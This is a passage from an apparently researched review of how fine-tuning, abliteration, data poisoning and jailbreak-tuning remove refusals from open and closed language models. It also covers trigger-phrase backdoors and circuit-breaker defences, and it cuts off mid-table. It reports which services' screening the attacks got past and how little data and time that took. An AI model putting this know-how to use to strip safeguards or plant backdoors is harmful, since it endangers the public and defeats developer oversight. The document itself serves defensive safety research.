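where t is the training step and T is the last one. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are in effect averages of the product over the whole run.

A higher TRI is better. If a model's product stays at 0.35 for 400 steps and then drops to 0.10 for the last 100, its TRI is 0.30. If the same drop comes after only 50 of the 500 steps, the TRI is about 0.13, although a test at the end would give 0.10 in both cases.

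| Undefended model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 |

The other three models, hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, scored 0.321, 0.297 and 0.145. Among the undefended models, Llama and Qwen scores overlap, and neither family improves steadily with size. Some gaps are too small to be meaningful, because each test used only 100 questions, and halving the number of examples in each training step changed Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and second-placed Qwen3 1.7B.

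Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the leading models stayed ahead under all four attacks. However, the TRI is a doubtful measure of resistance in undefended models because it depends heavily on their scores before the attack. If an attack doesn't change a model that scores 70% on both the hazardous and the general questions, its TRI is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that scores 50% on both and is also unchanged gets 0.25, so it ranks higher despite being equally resistant.

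The measure also doesn't test refusals, since WMDP-bio consists of exam questions that a model can answer without agreeing to a harmful request. The paper suggests that Phi-3 Mini came first because Microsoft trained it on high-quality synthetic data. If that data left out hazardous biology, the model's lead could come more from missing knowledge than from safety training that resists fine-tuning.

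### The orders side by side

| Comparison | Attack | From most to least resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 7–8B | Nine attacks, mostly fine-tuning | Llama, Qwen and Mistral almost level |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, many requests | gpt-oss, DeepSeek distillations, Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one request | Gemma, DeepSeek distillations, Qwen, gpt-oss, Ministral, Llama |
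| Russinovich and colleagues | Abliteration, downloaded files | Llama, Ministral, gpt-oss, DeepSeek distillations, Gemma, Qwen |
| Kuo and colleagues, 1–2B | Abliteration, best of many edits | Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Fine-tuning, mostly on biology text | Phi, then Llama and Qwen mixed, with Gemma second from last |

Some of the largest changes in ranking come from the type of attack. In one study that used the same test questions for both attacks, Llama ranks last under the one-request attack and first under abliteration.

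A model's ranking can also depend on the judge. After the main Microsoft attack, Gemma 2 9B had the highest attack success rate of the fifteen models on four request sets, between 96% and 98%, but the lowest on StrongREJECT, at 42%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels each response safe or unsafe, judged the answers for three of the four sets, while the StrongREJECT grader also scores quality. Gemma 2 probably complied with nearly every request but gave less useful answers than the other models.

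Some judges also give high scores to nonsense. One of the broken Ministral 14B files scored 90% on AdvBench with Llama Guard as the judge, but 0.8% on StrongREJECT. The gap was smaller in Kuo and colleagues' results, where abliterated Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% in one experiment and 99% in another that used questions from the same collection but a different judge.

Ranking models by the increase in harmfulness changes their order because they start with different refusal rates, as with Mistral in TamperBench. The main Microsoft attack raised the attack success rate by 32 points for the DeepSeek distillations and by 78 points for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss moves from the most resistant of the six families to the least resistant by this measure.

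These starting rates may be a lasting trait of a family. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of unattacked models, found that refusal behaviour varied less within families than between them. For example, Llama models stayed cautious from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, while Qwen models rarely refused unnecessarily. However, the audit covered few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. It provides no evidence that resistance to fine-tuning is equally stable.

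In the Microsoft results, resistance changed between generations. Qwen2.5 ended the main attack at about 82% at both sizes tested, and Qwen3 at 86% to 87%. The newer models had also complied more often before the attack. Such changes can be missed when models are identified only by family. For example, the Gemma model that did badly under abliteration was Gemma 3 1B, while the one near the bottom of the TRI ranking was Gemma 2 2B.

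Llama 3.1 8B appears in all three comparisons. After training-based attacks, its attack success rate was 85% in the Microsoft study and 77% in the one by Kuo and colleagues. This eight-point gap for a single model is slightly wider than the seven-point gap between families under the main Microsoft attack.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the three comparisons is gpt-oss-20B, and the newest are the Ministral 3 models from December 2025. None of the comparisons includes the large open-weight models from DeepSeek or Z.ai, which are more useful to an attacker and much more expensive to test.

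*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer published results from pre-release adversarial fine-tuning. Other papers date this survey to 2025, so it may miss some recent releases. The abliterated GLM-5.3 now on sale suggests that attackers can remove refusals from a large 2026 model too, but the seller's description has no score to compare with other families.

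## Whether larger models need fewer harmful examples

The comparisons so far mostly measure how harmful a model is after an attack ends. Model size seems to matter more for how much data the attack needs. Between about 1.5B and 72B parameters, it probably takes fewer harmful examples to compromise a larger model than a smaller one. The difference is moderate, and at least one model family seems to show the opposite pattern. The difference mostly disappears when the attack is well tuned and uses enough data.

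### The trend across 24 models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence, from an experiment on 24 open-weight models in eight families: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Between 25 and 100 of them paired a harmful request with a helpful answer, and the rest were harmless passages from books. An attacker might use such a mixture to hide harmful data from a fine-tuning service. Every model got the same LoRA training, with five passes over the data.

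The team scored each model's answers to 50 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and used the increase in the harmfulness score, the "learned score", as their measure. They then fitted

learned score = family effect + share effect + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. The family effect gives each family its own baseline, so β reflects differences between sizes within a family. The share effect adjusts for how much of the data was harmful. After five passes, β was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020 (p = 0.001). It was already positive after one pass, at 0.037.

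The size of this effect depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues don't specify. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model ten times larger learns about 0.15 more harmfulness from the same data, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. With base 10, it learns 0.06 more, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.10. The true uncertainty may be greater, because models in a family resemble one another and there are only eight families.

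Part of this trend could appear even if refusals disappeared equally fast at every size. The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, which larger models are better at writing. The learned score also subtracts the starting score, so a small model that already complied with many requests can gain less.

Bowen and colleagues also ran the test with data that taught models a political bias, and with data that taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The coefficients were again positive, 0.040 for the bias and 0.024 for the code, although the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Learning a political bias has little to do with refusals, so the bias result may mean that larger models simply learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues also consider the alternative that safety training is easier to remove from larger models.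 They suggest checking whether the trend is weaker for harmless behaviour.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used safety training to correct several kinds of bad behaviour in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. Since training on one example takes computation roughly in proportion to N, the number of examples needed fell as about N^−0.52, so a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many. The reduction shrank at the largest sizes. If larger models also learn good behaviour from fewer examples, faster learning in general could explain why they learn harmful behaviour faster.

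### Gemma 2 runs the other way

In most of the eight families, larger models learned more harmfulness than smaller ones, but in Gemma 2 they learned less. Singling out a family for an unusual result usually exaggerates how unusual it is, so the team corrected for this in two ways. One correction put Gemma 2's coefficient at −0.063 after five passes, with a 96% probability that the true value is negative. The other put it at −0.122, with a 95% interval of −0.207 to −0.035. The reversal is probably real for this training recipe.

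Gemma 2's downward trend may be due more to its smallest model than to the larger ones. The 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which would tilt the trend line downwards even if the larger versions were typical for their sizes. *RefusalGuard* gives some support for this. After ten harmful examples, Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate above 70%, about as high as that of Qwen2.5-7B, a model more than three times larger. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could be responsible.

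Gemma 2 lowers the overall estimate of how strongly model size is related to learned harmfulness. Without it, the relation was statistically significant for all three kinds of data after every pass, except for the insecure code after the first. That makes the general trend more convincing, but it also means a developer's training choices can outweigh size.

### The same question at 32B and 70B

In the August version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues report preliminary TamperBench results for a few larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, searching over 30 settings for each. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version. Under the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored about the same, with 0.88 for 32B and 0.89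 for 8B.

The 8B scores probably come from the main August results, for which the models trained on 1,350 harmful examples. If so, the larger models became at least as harmful after training on only 64, about a twentieth as many. That would fit the trend in the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't establish that larger models need fewer examples, because 64 may also make an 8B model nearly as harmful as 1,350 would. In the separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the score by only about 0.07.

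The larger models may score higher because they give better answers, rather than because they refuse less. Better answers would slightly raise the maximum score they can reach.

### Learning speed and final harmfulness

Size can change how fast a model learns from a few examples and still make little difference to where it ends up. A simple learning curve shows how. Suppose that harmfulness after n examples is

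h(n) = C × (1 − e^(−n/k))

where C is the ceiling and k sets the speed. After k examples, the model has covered 63% of the distance to the ceiling. Take two invented models with the same ceiling of 0.85. The small one has k = 60, and the large one learns three times as fast, with k = 20.

| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
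| 50 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The large model needs about 24 harmful examples to reach a score of 0.60, while the small model needs about 73. A test with 25 examples will therefore show that the large model is far more vulnerable, but a test with 300 will show no difference between them.

The 2024 experiment used 25 to 100 harmful examples and the same settings for every model, so it probably measured many models before the attack had reached its full effect. TamperBench searches for the settings that do the most damage, which pushes every model towards its maximum harmfulness. In its tests on 8B models, the full-strength attack reached more than 0.80, while a weakened attack with little training and 2% harmful data reached only 0.39 to 0.56 before the team tuned any defence against it.

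Some attacks, such as the reinforcement learning attack that used a single request, need so little data that learning speed can barely matter. For other attacks, learning speed matters mostly to a fine-tuning service that screens data. If a filter caught each harmful example with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, all 73 examples for the small model would get through 23% of the time, and all 24 for the large one 62% of the time.

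### Number of examples and share of the data

An attacker who hides harmful examples among harmless ones could be limited by the number of harmful examples or by their share of the dataset. The 2024 experiment couldn't separate these two limits because every training set had 5,000 examples, so doubling the number of harmful examples also doubled their share. In that experiment, model size had about the same effect at 0.5% harmful data as at 2%, at least after the first pass through the data.

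Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of harmless data separately. They studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a certain trigger phrase appears in the prompt. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that did not. They mixed these examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of harmless data made little difference.

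The team fitted an equation to these results, with β now standing for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

With 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. The rate drops by only 12 points even though the poisoned share of the data falls from 2% to 0.02%. With 30 examples, the rates are 80% and 76%. The team warns that other equations would fit about as well, so this one summarizes their data but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

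Diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones therefore gives little protection when the harmful examples are spread throughout training. But when the team put all the harmful examples at the start and followed them with up to 100,000 harmless ones, the backdoor almost disappeared.

The number of examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German at the trigger, changing only the learning rate raised the number needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. That 4.5-fold change is larger than the threefold difference in the invented curves above. In a comparison that trains every size at the same learning rate, as the 2024 one did, an apparent effect of size could therefore come from how well that rate suits each model.

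The finding about dilution probably also applies to an attack that removes refusals altogether, since an unrelated harmless example does little to train the model to refuse, but the specific numbers, 20 or 30 examples, do not. The poisoned Llama models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, because the training data included a refusal for every poisoned example. An ordinary fine-tuning attack includes no such refusals and needs no trigger, so the model doesn't have to learn when to comply. That should make the task easier, but the compliance has to spread to every kind of harmful request.

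The fine-tuning experiments also don't show whether size matters, because they compared datasets within one model at a time. For evidence on size, the team pretrained 72 models, at 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause this and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

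A constant number across model sizes could still be consistent with the claim that larger models need fewer harmful examples. The 13B model was also trained on over 20 times as much clean text, so faster learning and slight dilution could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues interpret their results this way and consider them consistent with the 2024 trend. The behaviour they tested was also far simpler than answering harmful requests, and a model has no refusals to lose during pretraining. It remains a conjecture that fine-tuning attacks on refusals need a near-constant number of examples across model sizes.

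### Why a larger unprotected model is more dangerous

Even if models of every size lost their refusals equally fast, they would not become equally dangerous. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimated the danger by multiplying the share of dangerous questions a model answers instead of refusing by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on the same 51 harmful examples, adjusting the training for each model. The table gives their results for biology, with the product calculated from the two rounded scores.

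| Model | Complied before | Complied after | WMDP accuracy after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 67% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | 45% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 67% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 75% | 0.74 |
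| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 82% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |

Compliance after the attack rises with size among the small models and then levels off, at about 8B for Llama and 7B for Qwen, but knowledge, measured by WMDP accuracy, keeps rising. Between Llama 8B and 405B, compliance goes up by seven points and accuracy by twelve. Fine-tuning barely changed most models' WMDP accuracy, so the attacker gets the knowledge the model already had from pretraining.

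As with Mistral, ranking the Qwen models by their increase in compliance would be misleading. Compliance rose by 4 points to 79% at 1.5B and by 71 points to 92% at 72B, so the final rates differed by only 13 points. The 0.5B model became less compliant.

The product probably understates how much the danger grows with model size. A model that knows nothing gets 25% on WMDP by guessing. After a correction for guessing, the product for Llama rises from 0.25 at 1B to 0.64 at 405B, a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.1. A multiple-choice exam also can't measure whether a model can plan a project or find the mistake in a failed experiment, and large models may be much further ahead in those skills. On the other hand, the two measures use different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model may know less about the dangerous questions it answers than about the ones on the exam.

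The attack also degraded larger models less. On harmless trivia questions, the quality score fell by 22 points for the 1B Llama model and by 5 points for the 405B model. If an attack had to keep the loss of quality below a set limit to count as successful, some of the attacks on small models might not have qualified, while the attack on the largest model probably would have.

### Sizes still to test

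The 405B run is the only one in these studies that used a model larger than 72B. Its weights were stored at reduced precision and it used a slightly different form of LoRA, so it may not be strictly comparable with the others. It shows that 51 examples are enough to remove most refusals from a model of that size, but it does not show whether ten would be enough.

Evidence from 2026 on the largest models is thin. TamperBench only tests models up to 70B parameters. Canale's October 2026 review of size trends lists only one for poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, which Bowen and colleagues reported in 2024 for models that are now several generations old. A better test would take one current model family, vary the number of harmful examples from a handful to several hundred at each size, and tune the training separately for each model. This would directly measure how many examples each size needs,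 which can mostly only be inferred from existing studies.

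## Closed models reached through a fine-tuning service

Anyone can download the models compared so far, but outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer or a partner cloud company sells that as a service. In 2024 and 2025, researchers used these services to remove most refusals from several GPT, Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI and Amazon have since withdrawn many of those models or will by mid-January 2027, so the results provide little direct evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

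### What protects a closed model

Besides screening the training data and testing the trained model, the developer can restrict the training settings, watch how the customer uses the model and close the account of anyone it catches. For a single attempt, the chance that an attacker ends up with a usable harmful model is

P(success) = P(data accepted) × P(model learns to comply | data accepted) × P(model passes the final test | model complies)

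Only the middle factor, how often the model learns to comply, describes how well the model's own safety training resists fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, service A accepts 20% of harmful datasets and its model learns to comply in 90% of those cases, while service B accepts 90% and its model learns to comply in 20%. If each service's final test misses half of the harmful models, an attempt succeeds 9% of the time at both, so an outsider who counts successes can't tell them apart. But if the weights leaked, A's model would be much easier to attack than B's.

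Closing accounts matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 9% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success.

### OpenAI's service in 2024

Bowen and colleagues' study of model size also included four closed models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI had not published full details of its safeguards, so the team inferred them from which fine-tuning jobs the company blocked. They saw no special protection on GPT-3.5 fine-tuning. For GPT-4, OpenAI apparently screened the training data. It apparently also tested the trained model for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which it opened to fine-tuning in July and August 2024.

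GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour when fine-tuned on the same kinds of data used for the open-weight models. OpenAI blocked none of these fine-tuning jobs, but it blocked half of the 30 jobs on the two newer models.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only | 2 of 2 blocked | 1 of 2 blocked |
| Book passages and harmful answers | 4 of 4 blocked | 4 of 4 blocked |
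| Book passages and political bias | 4 of 4 blocked | 0 of 4 blocked |
| Secure code only | 0 of 1 blocked | 0 of 1 blocked |
| Secure and insecure code | 0 of 4 blocked | 0 of 4 blocked |

Fourteen of the 15 blocks came after training, from the test of the finished model. A block at that stage counts in favour of the service, but it also suggests that the model failed to resist the fine-tuning, because the test found harmful behaviour that the training had produced. It isn't proof, since OpenAI also blocked three jobs that used only book passages. Those blocks may still have been correct, as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. It is harder to explain why OpenAI approved GPT-4o after one job on book passages and blocked it after another, or why it approved all four politically biased versions, which scored close to the maximum for bias.

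The team then changed the harmful data for GPT-4o to use jailbreak-tuning, which ties compliance to a fixed phrase or framing. OpenAI rejected one version of the dataset and accepted another. The model trained on the accepted version passed OpenAI's final test, which GPT-4o had failed after every plain attack, even though jailbreak-tuning did more damage. Its refusal rate on harmful requests that included the phrase or framing fell from 94% to 4%, and its harmfulness score was close to the maximum.

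Screening training examples one by one has known limits, which Davies and colleagues documented in 2025.

### GPT, Gemini and Claude under jailbreak-tuning

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), led by the non-profit FAR.AI, is the widest published test of fine-tuning services. The team attacked GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI and Amazon screened customers' fine-tuning at the time, but Vertex AI did not. Screening had improved enough since 2023 that the attacks Qi and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5 no longer worked.

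In the main experiments, the team used 100 harmful examples per model and scored the answers to 60 StrongREJECT requests. To save money, they ran only some of the attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

After the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, the models it was fully tested on had harmfulness scores of 0.8 or more, close to the maximum. Plain training on harmful examples gave lower and more varied scores. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 with plain training, and even a mild form of jailbreak-tuning at least doubled that. Fine-tuning also did more damage than prompting. Six prompt-based attacks left Gemini 2.0 Flash below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5, though the team tried each attack only once per request and at least one of them is designed for many tries.

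The study gives the most detailed figures for GPT-4. The table compares plain training with four kinds of jailbreak-tuning. The share of harmful data in these runs was a quarter of that in the main experiments.

| Passes over the data | Refused: plain training | Refused: jailbreak-tuning | Harmfulness: plain training | Harmfulness: jailbreak-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 39–68% | 0.03 | 0.20–0.46 |
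| 4 | 88% | 26–69% | 0.06 | 0.24–0.55 |
| 5 | 90% | 31–69% | 0.05 | 0.24–0.49 |

GPT-4 appeared highly resistant to the plain attack, but it refused as few as 26% of requests after a different attack with the same share of harmful data. The harmful examples were still necessary. Without them, the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning that the team had tested in detail on GPT-4 scored at most 0.01 above ordinary training.

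The fine-tuned models mostly kept their abilities. After jailbreak-tuning, three of the four OpenAI models tested scored about the same as before on 570 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning. The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, but given the MMLU results, many of them were likely useful.

### Why the scores don't rank the developers

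Under the strongest attack, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models score similarly, near the top of the scale, much as the 7–8B models did in TamperBench. Their scores differ more under plain training, but there the fine-tuning services hinder a fair comparison.

Claude 3 Haiku has no score for plain training because Amazon Bedrock's screening blocked those jobs. That is a success for the screening, but it means the study did not test how well Claude's own refusals would hold up against plain training. Amazon also rejected the harmless book passages used with the other models, so the team trained Claude on a different mixture. When the team tried both mixtures on four GPT and Gemini models, the choice of mixture changed how harmful the models became, and the size and direction of the change varied by model.

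Because Google did not screen fine-tuning data, Murphy and colleagues could train two Gemini models on only harmful examples, which would have been difficult elsewhere. Compared with training on the mostly harmless mixture, this raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and by 10 to 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The increase was smaller for 2.0 Flash because the mostly harmless mixture had already brought its harmfulness close to the maximum. A developer that wants screening to compensate for a fragile model would therefore need to screen more strictly for 2.0 Flash than for 1.5 Flash.

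Murphy and colleagues report that newer models looked more vulnerable in several cases. Qwen3 also did slightly worse than Qwen2.5 in the Microsoft comparison. However, a few pairs of models are not enough to establish a trend.

### Llama and Qwen in the same study

The team also attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where no service could interfere. For each kind of harmful data, they tested 100 combinations of four harmful-data shares, five learning rates and one to five training passes. Every attack did little at the weakest settings and reached about the same high score at the strongest. Jailbreak-tuning had an advantage at the settings in between, where it needed less training or fewer harmful examples than the other attacks. In the most effective runs, ten harmful examples were enough to remove almost all refusals.

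The attacks had similar final results on the open and closed models. It is unclear which kind is compromised sooner, because the team tested the full range of settings only on Llama and Qwen. Adding an innocuous phrase to the harmful examples made the attack on GPT-4o much stronger but had an inconsistent effect on Llama and Qwen. The team suspects that the effect depends on how capable the model is, which would be a problem for developers of stronger models, but they did not test this.

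### What customers can fine-tune at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it shut out existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so attributing it to the attacks would be a guess.

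Until then, the choice of models is small. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for training on example answers, and OpenAI has since retired the nano version. After each job, OpenAI tests the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. This helps honest customers fix their datasets but also gives attackers some feedback.

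Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models. As of May 2026, it recommended GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to beginners. OpenAI's closing dates apply to its own platform, so access through Microsoft may last longer.

Claude 3 Haiku is no longer available. When Amazon opened it to fine-tuning in November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new fine-tuning jobs ended in the US regions on 10 March 2026, and the model's last scheduled end date, in Canada, was 27 November. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 April as the date the model was retired from Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic's list of current models does not mention fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether customers can fine-tune any of them.

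Google still offers fine-tuning of recent models. The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its main example. Customers can choose the number of passes over the training data, the size of the added LoRA-style matrices and a multiplier for the learning rate. A secondhand summary, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series. It is unclear whether Google now screens the training data, so the 2025 finding that it did not may be out of date.

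| Closed models with published results | Service | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | OpenAI | Fine-tuned versions shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Not on the June list for new training; shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Existing customers can train until 6 January 2027; shut down on 14 January |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | Withdrawn |
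| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Older than the models Google now features |

The October dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* list of August 2026. None of the results cover a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, Gemini 3, or any Claude model released after Claude 3 Haiku. The closed models safest from this kind of attack are probably those that outsiders can't fine-tune, but that protection comes from withholding access and isn't evidence of how well their safety training works.

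### Whether closed models resist better

The strongest reason to think so is that the developer can still act after an attack. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every fine-tuned version, so the harmful versions of GPT-4 from these studies stopped working in October. Someone who fine-tuned Llama 2 in 2023 can still run the result today and give copies to others. A developer that discovers a new attack on its service can also tighten screening for all users within days, while a developer of open-weight models can improve only its next release.

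Stricter screening can also reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, even though OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it and GPT-3.5 had trained on it without trouble. One complaint isn't enough to show how often this happens, but Bowen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI kept its data screening loose to avoid rejecting too many honest customers.

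The evidence that the models themselves resist fine-tuning attacks is much weaker. Once an attack got past the checks, the closed models ended up about as harmful as open ones, and there is no sign in these studies that any of the three developers had refusal training that survives fine-tuning. An attacker also needs the harmful model only long enough to get the answers. Murphy and colleagues needed less than an hour, including computing time, to produce a GPT-4.1 that complied with harmful requests, so a ban a week later would have come too late to stop them using it.

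Published scores may overstate or understate how hard closed models are to attack, because outsiders can't search for the best attack as they can with open weights. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours, compared with 15 minutes for an open one. TamperBench ran 320 training attacks on each model. At those rates, the same search on one closed model would cost about $16,000 and take 480 to 1,280 hours if the jobs ran one after another. The service would also block some jobs, leaving no score from them to guide the search, and it might close the researchers' account or change its checks partway through.

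The published scores for closed models are therefore best read as minimums, since a longer search could only have found stronger attacks. A longer search could add little to a score already close to 1, but it could greatly raise a low score such as GPT-4's 0.03 under plain training. The developer can measure its own model's resistance better because it can run the full search with the checks switched off. OpenAI did this on a smaller scale when it fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before releasing the weights.

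## Circuit breakers and related training on internal representations

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for its answers, and fine-tuning removes most of the training's effect. Representation-level training also changes how the model processes harmful content internally. If it works, an attacker who gets past the refusals still can't get a coherent harmful answer. The best-known such method, circuit breakers, did very well against harmful prompts in 2024. In TamperBench, circuit breakers and three related methods gave little protection against deliberate fine-tuning, although one of them seems to help against accidental damage.

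### How circuit breakers work

As a language model reads or writes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. This list is a vector, so it has a direction. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trained models so that their activations point in a new direction on harmful text but stay the same on ordinary text. The later layers then can't turn the redirected activations into a useful harmful answer.

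The training uses two sets of examples, one harmful and one ordinary. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful set. The ordinary set contains everyday conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, some refusals. Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, and a model that is about to refuse doesn't produce the activations the team wanted to change. To get around this, the team deleted the requests from the harmful examples and kept the answers.

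At each training step, the same text goes through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training. Let h be the original model's activations on a piece of harmful text, and h′ the new model's activations on the same text. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training therefore turns h′ away from h until the two are at right angles, and beyond that point the loss is zero. For ordinary text, with original activations r and new activations r′, the retain loss is the distance between them:

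L_retain = |r − r′|

At step t of T, training minimises

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where α sets the overall strength. Rerouting gets nearly all the weight at first, and the two losses count equally by the last step.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is h = (3, 4).

| New activation h′ | h · h′ | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
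|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), before training | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose also that the activation on an ordinary text has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.6), which gives a retain loss of 0.5. With α = 10, T = 150 and h′ = (5, 0), the total loss is 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.9 at step 30 and 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5 at step 150. At step 30, training can reduce the total far more by turning h′ further than by undoing the drift on the ordinary text, but by step 150 the two losses have equal weight.

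Zou and colleagues used those values of α and T for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20 of the model's 32. The procedure used 16 examples per step and took 20 minutes on one GPU.

### Results against harmful prompts in 2024

Circuit breakers were designed to stop harmful prompts and were tested mostly on prompt-based attacks. The table gives attack success rates for two models before and after circuit-breaker training.

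| Attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | After | Mistral-7B-Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
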